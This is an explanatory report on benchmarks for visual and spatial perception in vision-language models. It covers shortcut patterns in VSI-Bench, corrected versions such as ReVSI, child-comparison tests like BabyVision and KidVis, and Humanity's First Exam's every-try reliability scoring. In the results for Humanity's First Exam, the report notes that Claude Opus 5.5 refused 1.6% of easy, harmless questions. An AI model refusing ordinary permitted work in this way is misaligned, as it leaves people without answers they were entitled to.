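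The figures for individual benchmarks are uncertain. In repeat runs, the gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points. The change on MMMU was −0.7 by probability but +5.4 by plain accuracy, the same as the gain on MMStar. The test also used only 847 MMMU questions, against 5,130 for VSI-Bench, which left the model much less to learn from. The difference between the benchmarks made from templates and the others is still large enough to hold despite these uncertainties.

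### Knowledge shortcuts and statistical shortcuts

MMMU had almost no patterns for the text-only model to learn, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge shortcuts, which use what a model learned about the world before it was given the benchmark, from statistical shortcuts, which use regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers.

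LLaVA-OneVision, which comes with language models of three sizes, illustrates the difference. On MMMU, its score without images rose with the size of the language model, and a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, its score without the video stayed flat across all three sizes, and the improvement came from vision. Knowing more about the world evidently helps little in guessing how many chairs are in a particular room.

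VSI-Bench's counting questions are easy to guess once one knows that more than half of the answers are "2". The program that writes the questions skips objects that appear only once in a room, since counting them would be trivial, and objects that appear more than once tend to come in pairs. Always answering "2" scores 62%, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench. That is higher than the share of answers that are "2" because the reply also earns 40% credit when the true number is 3.

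In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases in none of 42. This is probably because photographers stand nearer to a desk with books on it than to the furniture along the wall. A model that had learned to pick books and reject bookcases would be right on nearly all the questions that include either object, without judging any depth.

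Both kinds of shortcut work on some questions. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, and a model could learn that size from the benchmark's answers or from a kitchen catalogue. A simple program that used little more than the average size of each kind of object scored 61.4% on the size questions, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. Ceiling lights test sight better because their sizes vary more, with an average of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm.

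Models can learn a benchmark's statistical shortcuts without training on its test answers, because developers of spatial models often generate training questions about other rooms in the same way as the benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 such questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them. The similar gain without video suggests that most of the improvement came from learning these shortcuts rather than from better spatial understanding.

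### Removing the predictable questions

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question. The filters removed 2,768 questions (54%) whose answers were easy to predict, such as those about objects that are nearly the same size as others of their kind. On the remaining questions, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 32.0 without the videos, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with them, down from 57.1. The gain from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

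Removing more than half of a benchmark can change the scores regardless of which questions are removed, so the researchers also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The gain from the videos stayed at 12.4 points on average. For Cambrian-S, a model trained for spatial tasks, the gain rose from 19.2 to 26.0 with the filters but only to 19.4 with random removal. So the gain depended on which questions were removed, at least for these two models. For five others, the filters changed the gain by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. These models scored lower without the videos, so the filters could lower those scores less.

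The same control shows that pruning does not fix MMMU. When the researchers removed the 100 questions on which the text-only model had learned most, the gain from the images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that random removal produced.

Pruning made VSI-Bench cleaner but also changed its mix of questions. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the pruned and original versions are not directly comparable.

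### VSI-Bench corrected

*ReVSI* describes two further faults, both of which come from basing the answers to questions about videos on 3D scans. The scans are imperfect, so their labels omit some objects that are visible in the video and give others the wrong size. The answers are also written for the whole video, while many models receive only 16 to 64 still frames from it, so a correct answer may depend on objects that appear in none of those frames.

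The makers of ReVSI labelled 381 rooms again by hand, wrote new questions and prepared separate answers for each number of frames. They brought back objects that appear once and left out beds and toilets, whose sizes hardly vary. This table gives some scores on both versions:

| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Average, VSI-Bench | Average, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
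| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| Cambrian-S, 7 billion | 73.2 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 49.1 |
| Most common answer | 62.1 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 31.4 |

On the old counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than a program that always answers "2". On the new ones it did better, while Qwen3-VL and Cambrian-S scored lower than a program that always gives the most common answer. Cambrian-S had ranked first among the models, but with the new questions Gemini 3 Pro led by a wide margin. Unlike in the MMGist audit, the faulty questions would have misled anyone choosing a model.

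The researchers then removed every frame that showed the object, which made 0 the right count. People always got this right. GPT-5.2 was right 74.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, but none of the six models with special spatial training scored above 8.1%. Most of those six were trained on questions generated the way VSI-Bench's are, and the answer to such questions is rarely if ever 0. When the video was completely black, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.2% of the time. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model without the special training, was right 1.2% of the time and usually reported two objects.

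Models that top VSI-Bench in 2026 still lose more points than others on ReVSI, the corrected version. *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) reports that its own model, which led its comparison on VSI-Bench, scored 14.9 points lower on ReVSI, while the model it was developed from dropped by 6.3. In October 2026, *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reported 60.2% on ReVSI, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, for a method that uses Qwen3-VL without further training.

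Models trained for spatial tasks also do far worse on them than on everyday recognition. *GT-VLM* (2026), one such model, scored 88.5% on MMBench in November 2026 but 67.4% on VSI-Bench and 39.1% on MMSI-Bench, whose questions each include several images.

The leading general models do well on some spatial questions and badly on others. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes 500 questions about 20 filmed scenes. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship until November, scored 71.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than a year older, scored 74.2%. The difference is 12 questions, too few to rank the two. GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% of the height questions right and 92.8% of the relative position questions, but only 27.4% of the distance questions.

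### Two photographs of one place

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if two photographs show the same objects, as a person knows whether three chairs seen from the door are the same three seen from the window. It has 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of real places, and 700 of them require the model to count objects of one kind across both photographs.

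When both photographs show the same objects, or one shows only some of the objects in the other, the right answer is the larger of the two counts. In the complementary pairs, each photograph shows something the other lacks. If one shows chairs A, B and C and the other shows B, C and D, there are four chairs, but the larger count is three and the sum is six. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise that B and C are the same chairs in both photographs.

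| Model | Same objects in both | One has a subset | Complementary | Contradictions | Which is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 38.5% | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 70.0% | 70.7% | 34.0% | 49.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 43.3% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 75.0% |

All twelve models did worst on the complementary pairs. Difficulty matching objects is probably only part of the reason. Without any images, Qwen3-VL got 37.5% of the first kind of question right and 7.0% of the complementary ones, so the complementary answers are harder to guess, perhaps because they are larger numbers, which are also harder to count. Better evidence comes from asking the models about each photograph alone. On the complementary pairs, LLaVA-OneVision-2's answer for both photographs matched the larger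 of its two separate counts 62% of the time and their sum only 4.5% of the time, so it was mostly reporting the count from one photograph. Qwen3-VL's answer matched the larger count 39% of the time.

For the contradictions, the researchers used an image generator to add an object to one photograph of a pair. The photographs contradict each other if the second shows the same spot without the object, but not if that spot is out of its view. Guessing would score 50%, and the twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%. Two of them answered that every pair was consistent.

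The models did much better when asked which of two objects was nearer to a third, though they could get some of these answers from the text alone. Qwen3-VL scored 63.7% on these questions without the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have relied on which objects are usually found together.

Reasoning at length did not help with counting. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL got 26.5% of the complementary pairs right, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary version. When both photographs showed the same objects, the reasoning version got 59.0% and the ordinary version 70.0%.

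One likely cause is that models treat the frames of a video as separate flat pictures. In *Cambrian-P*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the camera's position and direction in each frame as well as answer questions. It scored 4.5 to 6.5 points higher on VSI-Bench and a related video benchmark than a version without the camera training. Both versions learned to answer spatial questions, so template patterns alone can hardly explain the gain.

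## BabyVision: visual skills that small children have

Babies can tell shapes apart and follow a moving object before they understand words. The spatial benchmarks ask about objects such as sofas and kettles, so a model can use what it has read about them. Chen, Xie and colleagues tried to remove that help in *BabyVision*, a benchmark released in January 2026. Its 388 picture puzzles need little language or knowledge, and many could come from a children's activity book.

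The researchers took the 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones and collected about 4,000 candidates, leaving out pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. For each usable picture, annotators wrote a question, its answer and a proof that the answer was correct. Two experts, working independently, had to accept the question and answer. About a third of the questions are multiple-choice. The others ask for a short answer such as a number, which is harder to guess.

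### Four domains and two puzzles

The puzzles fall into four domains. The table gives the scores from January 2026 for adults and three of the eleven main models:

| Domain | Examples | Questions | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Find a figure's shadow, or the odd one out | 163 | 92.3% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Visual tracking | Follow a tangled line, or solve a maze | 83 | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
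| Spatial perception | Count stacked blocks, or pick the side view | 91 | 94.7% | 46.2% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Pattern recognition | Continue a series of rotations or reflections | 51 | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 17.0% |
| All | | 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

This report swaps the two scores that the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro for fine-grained discrimination and spatial perception. The swapped scores match the model's scores on the individual types of puzzle, which also add up to the published total.

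One tracking puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the cup's line goes left, curves down, runs along the bottom and ends at the green bin. It then matched the apple core to the blue bin. It matched the newspaper to the yellow bin, which is correct, but only because no other bin was left. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at a crossing.

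In a puzzle from the first domain, the task is to find the piece that fills a gap in a structure made of hexagons. Gemini 3 Pro chose D instead of the correct piece, B. It described each piece briefly, such as a "shoulder" on B and a narrow "neck" on D, and then compared the descriptions. But whether a piece fits depends only on its outline, and two pieces that both have a shoulder can have different outlines.

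### The comparison with children

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the full set. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, answered a 20-question version during one 45-minute lesson. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one that consistently scored higher, but it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

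Each question in the short version is worth five points, so the comparison is rough. It also doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. If Gemini 3 Pro was 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored at most 80%, and the three-year-olds scored less than that.

### Scores since January

By July, January's scores were out of date. That month Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published BabyVision results for models that could run Python code while answering. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. The highest of these scores is within four points of the adults' score.

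Python changes what the test measures, because a model can use it to enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or run a path-finding program on a maze. The rise from 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 81.2% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects both a better model and better tools. Tools and image preparation can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. In *ResVision* (2026), published in November, four models averaged about 44% when they received the pictures in the ordinary way, and about 72% with a method that resizes pictures more carefully and lets the model inspect parts of them. Both averages are calculated from the scores for the four domains.

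Models that score high on BabyVision can still fail other puzzles that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions of 17 kinds, including counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 9 questions right (10.6%), and it got 2 right without the pictures. Claude Fable 5 got 3 right.

### Whether the picture gets lost in words

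Chen and colleagues attribute the failures on BabyVision to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, a model translates a picture into a language-like form before it reasons. This form can capture "a red car on a road", but it loses details that language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross.

This is not literally how these models work, because visual tokens are not words and in many designs stay available to the language model while it writes its answer. But the model writes out its reasoning in words, and it may come to rely on its own description instead of the picture. That version of the claim fits the hexagon puzzle, but it fits another of the paper's examples less well. Asked for the side view of a block structure, Gemini 3 Pro worked out column heights of 4, 4, 3 and 2 and chose the matching option, which was wrong. A few numbers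 are enough to describe such a silhouette, so the model could have put the right answer into words if it had read the structure correctly.

A training experiment gives some support to the idea that models lose visual detail when they put it into words. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers, which mostly teaches a model to reason in longer and more orderly steps. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, a difference of about one question. Chen and colleagues argue that words help least with following a line. Tracking also gained least from the careful resizing in *ResVision*, rising from 40% to 51%, while fine-grained discrimination rose from 42% to 78%. The gain in discrimination counts against the idea, because resizing improves the picture before the language model has written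 anything. Some of the detail that models seemed to lose in words may never have reached them.

#### Answering by drawing

If words are the obstacle, a model that answers by drawing should do better. BabyVision-Gen tests this with 280 of the puzzles. An image generator must mark its answer on the picture, for example by circling the odd one out or drawing the route through a maze. Gemini 3 Flash grades each drawing by comparing it with a solution drawn by people. Its grades agreed with those of human graders on 96.1% of the drawings they checked.

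Among the image generators, which answered by drawing, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8%. In a separate check, people accepted 26.8% of Nano Banana Pro's drawings, still far below the 49.7% that Gemini 3 Pro scored by answering in words. The paper's introduction mentions promising gains in visual tracking, but this was the generators' worst domain, and the best of them scored 6.7%. All three scored zero on mazes and on tangled lines, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% of the mazes in words.

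Chen and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The generators are different models, and a drawn route has to match the reference exactly. A generator may also understand a maze but be unable to draw a clean line through it. Even so, the drawing test was the most direct test of the explanation, and it gives no evidence that getting rid of words helps.

#### Removing questions that a caption can answer

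EMMA, a 2025 benchmark of mathematics, science and coding problems, also targets information that words leave out. It excludes questions that language models could answer from the question text plus a caption of the image.

A caption filter is stricter than a text-only filter such as MMMU-Pro's. A caption only adds information to the question, so a caption filter should remove nearly every question that a text-only filter does. It also removes questions that need the image only for facts that someone could type out. For example, a text-only filter would keep MMMU's question about a stock index, but EMMA's caption filter would probably remove it if the caption listed the prices.

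The questions that survive the filter need something the caption left out, but words might still express it easily. A caption of the puzzle with the bins might say only that tangled lines join three objects to three bins. It could also say "The cup's line ends at the blue bin", but a caption writer who had not seen the question would have no reason to include that. The strength of the filter also depends on the quality of the captions, as it did in MMMU's own caption experiment. A caption filter is therefore a good way to find questions that test sight, but it can't show that their content can't be put into words.

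### KidVis: ten tasks and three children

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared models with children in *KidVis*, a benchmark of ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks include reading a clock, finding scattered numbers in order, choosing the missing piece of a jigsaw and counting the body parts of unusual animals, such as a cat with five legs. The tasks measure six abilities, and each task counts towards two of them.

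Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models, with 67.33, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.51. No model beat the children on any of the six abilities. GPT-5 came closest on visual memory (82.00 against 96.44) and was furthest behind on tracking (48.00 against 95.78). Three children are too few to show what children that age can usually do, and the strongest models in the test date from 2025, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

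Larger models did not do much better on KidVis, and this result is probably more reliable. Qwen3-VL scored 34.31 with four billion parameters, 38.58 with eight billion and 36.27 with 30 billion. KidVis scores seem to depend less on the strength of the language model than MMBench scores do, although scores in the thirties leave little room for differences to show.

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that models make tracking errors because cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines, so a model jumps to another line where two meet. On this view, the problem arises before any words are involved. Either explanation could account for a model following a line to the wrong bin.

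### GestaltBench: seeing the whole picture

Gestalt psychology studies how people combine separate marks into a whole, as when a ring of dots looks like a circle. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 2,813 pictures, most of which hide a word, a phrase, an animal or a person. It includes another 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison. In one picture, white ornaments on a park bench form the word "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, while GLM-5V-Turbo described seven ornate objects that looked like chess pieces.

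Seven people answered 60 questions each and averaged 66.43%. The best of 11 models, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69% on the full set, and the average model 18.68%. On the ordinary animal photographs the models averaged 78.39%. Three of the models also answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, and scored between 18% and 30% against the people's 67%. The total hides very different results for the 12 kinds of picture, eight of which are in the table:

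| What the picture contains | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored text | 37.1% | 78.5% |
| Chinese text with some strokes covered | 62.9% | 78.1% |
| An animal reduced to black and white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| A phrase split between letters and their shadow | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| An animal drawn with typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| An abstract portrait of a known person | 57.1% | 7.9% |
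| A word hidden in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% |
| An animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% |

Models beat people in the first four rows, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so in all four. Each human score comes from 35 answers, so the lead in the fourth row is less than one answer, but the other three are larger. Much of this text is in Chinese, which may be why the models did well on it, and people read mirrored writing slowly. Models failed almost completely when a second picture was hidden inside a coherent scene. They described the scene correctly but missed the hidden word or animal.

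Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o averaged 21.55% and GPT-5.5 averaged 15.57%. On animals drawn with typed characters, GPT-4o scored 47.35% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.93%. The researchers limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, which may disadvantage models that reason at length, though GPT-5.5 did as well as the others on ordinary photographs.

### Puzzles chosen because models fail them

The gap between people and models also depends on how the puzzles were chosen. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 easy visual questions correctly, and a researcher then removes 9,000 of the questions it got right. The model scores 50% on the remaining 1,000, though its visual ability has not changed. A benchmark built from pictures on which models are known to fail will show a large gap, even if those failures are rare in everyday use.

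The objection applies less to BabyVision and KidVis, which took their tasks from children's textbooks, developmental tests or theories of perception. It applies more to PerceptionBench, which Moonshot AI uses alongside BabyVision, because its questions were derived from the ways models fail on other benchmarks. The five models in Kimi's comparison scored between 47.2% and 59.7% on PerceptionBench, and the comparison gives no human score for it.

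People might also fail the same questions. Pu and colleagues had removed pictures whose hidden content people could not recognise, but nobody in their test solved 13 of the 120 sampled questions, and only 80 were solved by a majority.

Before looking at how models did, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore made sure in *HumanSightBench* that people could answer each question. The ByteDance benchmark, dated November 2026, has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, including reading text, following lines, judging orientation and reading charts. Three adults who had not seen any model's answers got 60 seconds per question. They could zoom in but not edit the picture. A question passed only if all three answered correctly and none found it ambiguous or dependent on special knowledge. The researchers also removed questions that could be answered without the image.

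GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 88.9% on BabyVision with Python, scored 37.2%. These scores are generous, because a model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. A model with a 30% chance on every attempt would pass about 66% of the questions, while a model that always repeated its answers would need an ordinary accuracy of 66% for the same score. Humanity's First Exam instead requires models to answer easy questions correctly every time.

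There is no overall human score to compare with these results. The three adults answered every question correctly because the researchers dropped or revised the questions the adults missed. A fourth person would probably make some mistakes, so the selection also makes people look more accurate than they are.

Testing people first answers the complaint that the questions are unfair. The selection effect remains, however, because Su and colleagues then dropped the questions that models answered easily, and some of their question types began as observed model failures. They do not identify the models used for this step or report how many questions they removed. They accept that their scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

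Some failures are convincing however the questions were selected. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. Counting was the weakest ability, with a best score of 27.5%, but the human check is harder to believe for counting. One question asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. Three people would have had to count them without a mistake, at less than 0.6 seconds per ring. Unless the rings form a regular pattern that makes counting quicker, that is not easy for an adult, let alone a small child.

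## Humanity's First Exam: getting easy questions right every time

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) on 24 November 2026. Unlike HumanSightBench, it requires a model to be right on every attempt. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants, and 79 of the families use images.

One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Several models from different companies got these two questions wrong. Other questions in the neon sign's family ask about each word's second letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant. Each has its own picture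 and answer but needs the same skills. Kelly and colleagues file this family under colour identification, but a model also has to read the words and count the letters, so you can't tell from a wrong colour which step failed.

### How the seeds were chosen

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts that showed leading models failing at simple tasks, and grouped such failures under 23 skills. They wrote new seed questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to fail it at least once in four tries. Variants of the seeds had to pass a similar test with seven models.

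Four people then tried each of the 315 remaining seeds, and the researchers kept the 251 that at least three people solved. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115 families, nearly half of those left.

As with HumanSightBench, the scores therefore do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. The filter was fairly mild, though, since one failure in 20 tries was enough. A question that all five models answered correctly 98% of the time would still have had a one-in-three chance of being kept. Also, 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the questions were finished, so their mistakes did not affect which seeds and variants the team wrote.

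### Right once and right every time

*τ-bench*, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all of *k* tries. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. MMBench's CircularEval is an earlier rule that is strict in the same way as pass^k.

Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated the measures from *c*, the number of correct answers among the six. In the table, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(6, 4) = 15.

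| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | c / 6 | A single try is right |
| pass@4 | 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4) | At least one of four tries at a question is right |
| pass^4 | C(c, 4) / C(6, 4) | All four tries at a question are right |
| family pass@4 | 1 − the product of (1 − pass@4) over the four questions | At least one of 16 tries in a family is right |
| family pass^4 | The product of pass^4 over the four questions | All 16 tries in a family are right |

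If a model answers each of a family's four questions six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong, the family's score falls from 100% to 33%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs of the question with the error leave out the wrong answer, so that question's pass^4 is 5/15.

Family pass@4, by contrast, is extremely lenient. All 18 models scored at least 98.5% on it, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail. The measure can't support that conclusion, because a model gets full marks for a family if it reliably solves one question and never solves the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.9% on pass@4, the single-question version, so there were about 11 questions it almost never got right.

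The table gives the results for half of the 18 models, each at its highest reasoning setting. The last three columns are family pass^4:

| Model | Single try | All families | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
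| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every try must be right. Caution explains part of the gap, since Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

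### Errors that repeat

The top five models average about 97% on a single try. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen in a family would be right 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The five models actually averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in certain families.

Errors could cluster by question or by family. If a model either always or never solved a given question, each family would have only four chances to fail, and the score would be 0.97⁴ ≈ 89%. If it failed whole families at a time, the score would be 97%. The observed average is close to 89%, so a model that misses a question tends to miss it again on the next try but usually gets the three related questions right. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question.

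Agents' successes and failures also cluster somewhat by task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If the tries were independent, the second figure would be about 2%.

Clustering also differs between models with nearly the same ordinary score. GPT-6.2 Sol solved 98.4% of questions at least once in four tries and 95.8% every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% at least once and 97.5% every time. Astra is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a question, while Sol more often gets the same question right on some tries and wrong on others. A benchmark that scores one attempt per question shows only a half-point gap between them. The difference matters in practice because asking several times and taking the most common answer would correct some of Sol's errors and hardly any of Astra's.

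Different models often fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers in total. That picture may be hard for all of them, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that most model errors on many older benchmarks came from bad labels or bad questions. Kelly and colleagues checked this family by hand, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers across the benchmark, it judged only 3% of them possibly correct. Still, people had tried only the seeds, never the variants. About 11 questions account for most of Astra's shortfall, so a few wrong answer keys would matter.

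### Three quarters of the errors are visual

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions have an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path makes up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting makes up 23%. In 173 of the 303 counting failures, the answer was only slightly off. Objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem.

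Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, chose the same cause 84% of the time and put visual errors at 72%, so the figure does not depend much on the judge. The weaker models affect it more than the stronger ones because every wrong answer counts equally. The four lowest-ranked models gave just over half of the wrong answers, and the top five gave only about 9%. For the leading models, the category scores are better evidence, and they also point to vision. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms and 69.9% on vision.

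People were most accurate on the vision seeds (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%), where they had no calculator. The order was reversed for models, which scored from 98% on mathematics and algorithms down to 83% on vision. Only the order is comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the models' figures cover only the 136 that were kept. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. Logical deduction was hardest for people, but models almost always got it right.

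This does not mean that people are more reliable overall. On the final seeds, a single person's answer was right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try score of each of the top 12 models. Nobody measured how often a person would get a whole family right on all four tries. If people made random errors 9.2% of the time, they would get all sixteen answers right about 21% of the time, which would place them second from last among the 18 models. The results are better evidence of what is hard for models than of how models compare with a careful person.

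### Why thinking longer helps little with pictures

Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at a low and a high reasoning setting. The higher setting raised family pass^4 by an average of 23 points on mathematics and algorithms but by less than four points on vision, calculated from the paper's figures. The gain was 1.9 points on object counting and 2.0 on following arrows and pointers.

With so few questions, results for individual models are noisy. Eight of the 18 did no better or worse on vision at the higher setting, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each gained about 20 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly better on vision with a little reasoning than with a lot, scoring 14.9% with none, 30.5% at the low setting and 29.2% at the high one.

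The models' advantage in mathematics depends on this extra reasoning. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon did worst on mathematics and algorithms and best on vision, as people did.

Reasoning can't recover a detail that the vision encoder never passed on. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models had to follow a single spiral line and list the coloured dots along it. GPT-5.4 listed all eight dots correctly in 94.7% of pictures when the spiral's turns were far apart, but in only 20.3% when they were close together, often because it jumped to the neighbouring turn. People's accuracy fell from 100% to 98.6%. Doubling the resolution didn't substantially restore the models' accuracy, and extra reasoning gave uneven gains at a high cost.

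The researchers then trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, using pictures with a line to follow and up to two other lines nearby. The probe could always identify the dot at the current position, but its accuracy in identifying the next dot along the line fell from 57.0% with no other lines to 36.6% with two. The loss had begun before the language model started to reason. This fits the path errors in Humanity's First Exam, though the researchers probed only small open models.

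A model may also rely on an early misreading. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement about the picture at the start of ten models' reasoning, on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Although the picture stayed available, nine of the ten recovered on fewer than 65% of the questions, and on average the models adopted the false claim 46% of the time. With a harmless opening sentence instead, accuracy stayed at about 94–96%. Because the false statements were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often models mislead themselves, but it does show that models don't always check a picture that is available to them.

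Longer reasoning does help when a question requires combining several observations. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), a benchmark of complex questions about videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate as its reasoning limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Humanity's First Exam has a similar pattern, with a gain of 18.7 points on questions that track positions through a series of moves. The neon sign question also needs some reasoning, since the model has to work through the words in order, but counting the mugs correctly depends mainly on seeing which ones steam.

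### Harder visual work

Humanity's First Exam covers tasks that a person can do in about a minute without training, in a single exchange and without tools. Google's Gemini generated most of the images, which don't represent the full range of real photographs. A model that can't reliably count mugs is a poor choice for counting cells under a microscope, but passing the exam doesn't show that a model can recognise a cell.

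Inconsistency may also take a different form in professional work, where the right answer is often less clear-cut. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes five identical runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 43 home video clips. Accuracy averaged 73.0%, and the best and worst runs were seven points apart, a difference of three clips. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the clips got different labels in repeated runs, depending on the set-up. Such labels change most often in borderline cases, which the exam's audit for ambiguity was designed to exclude.

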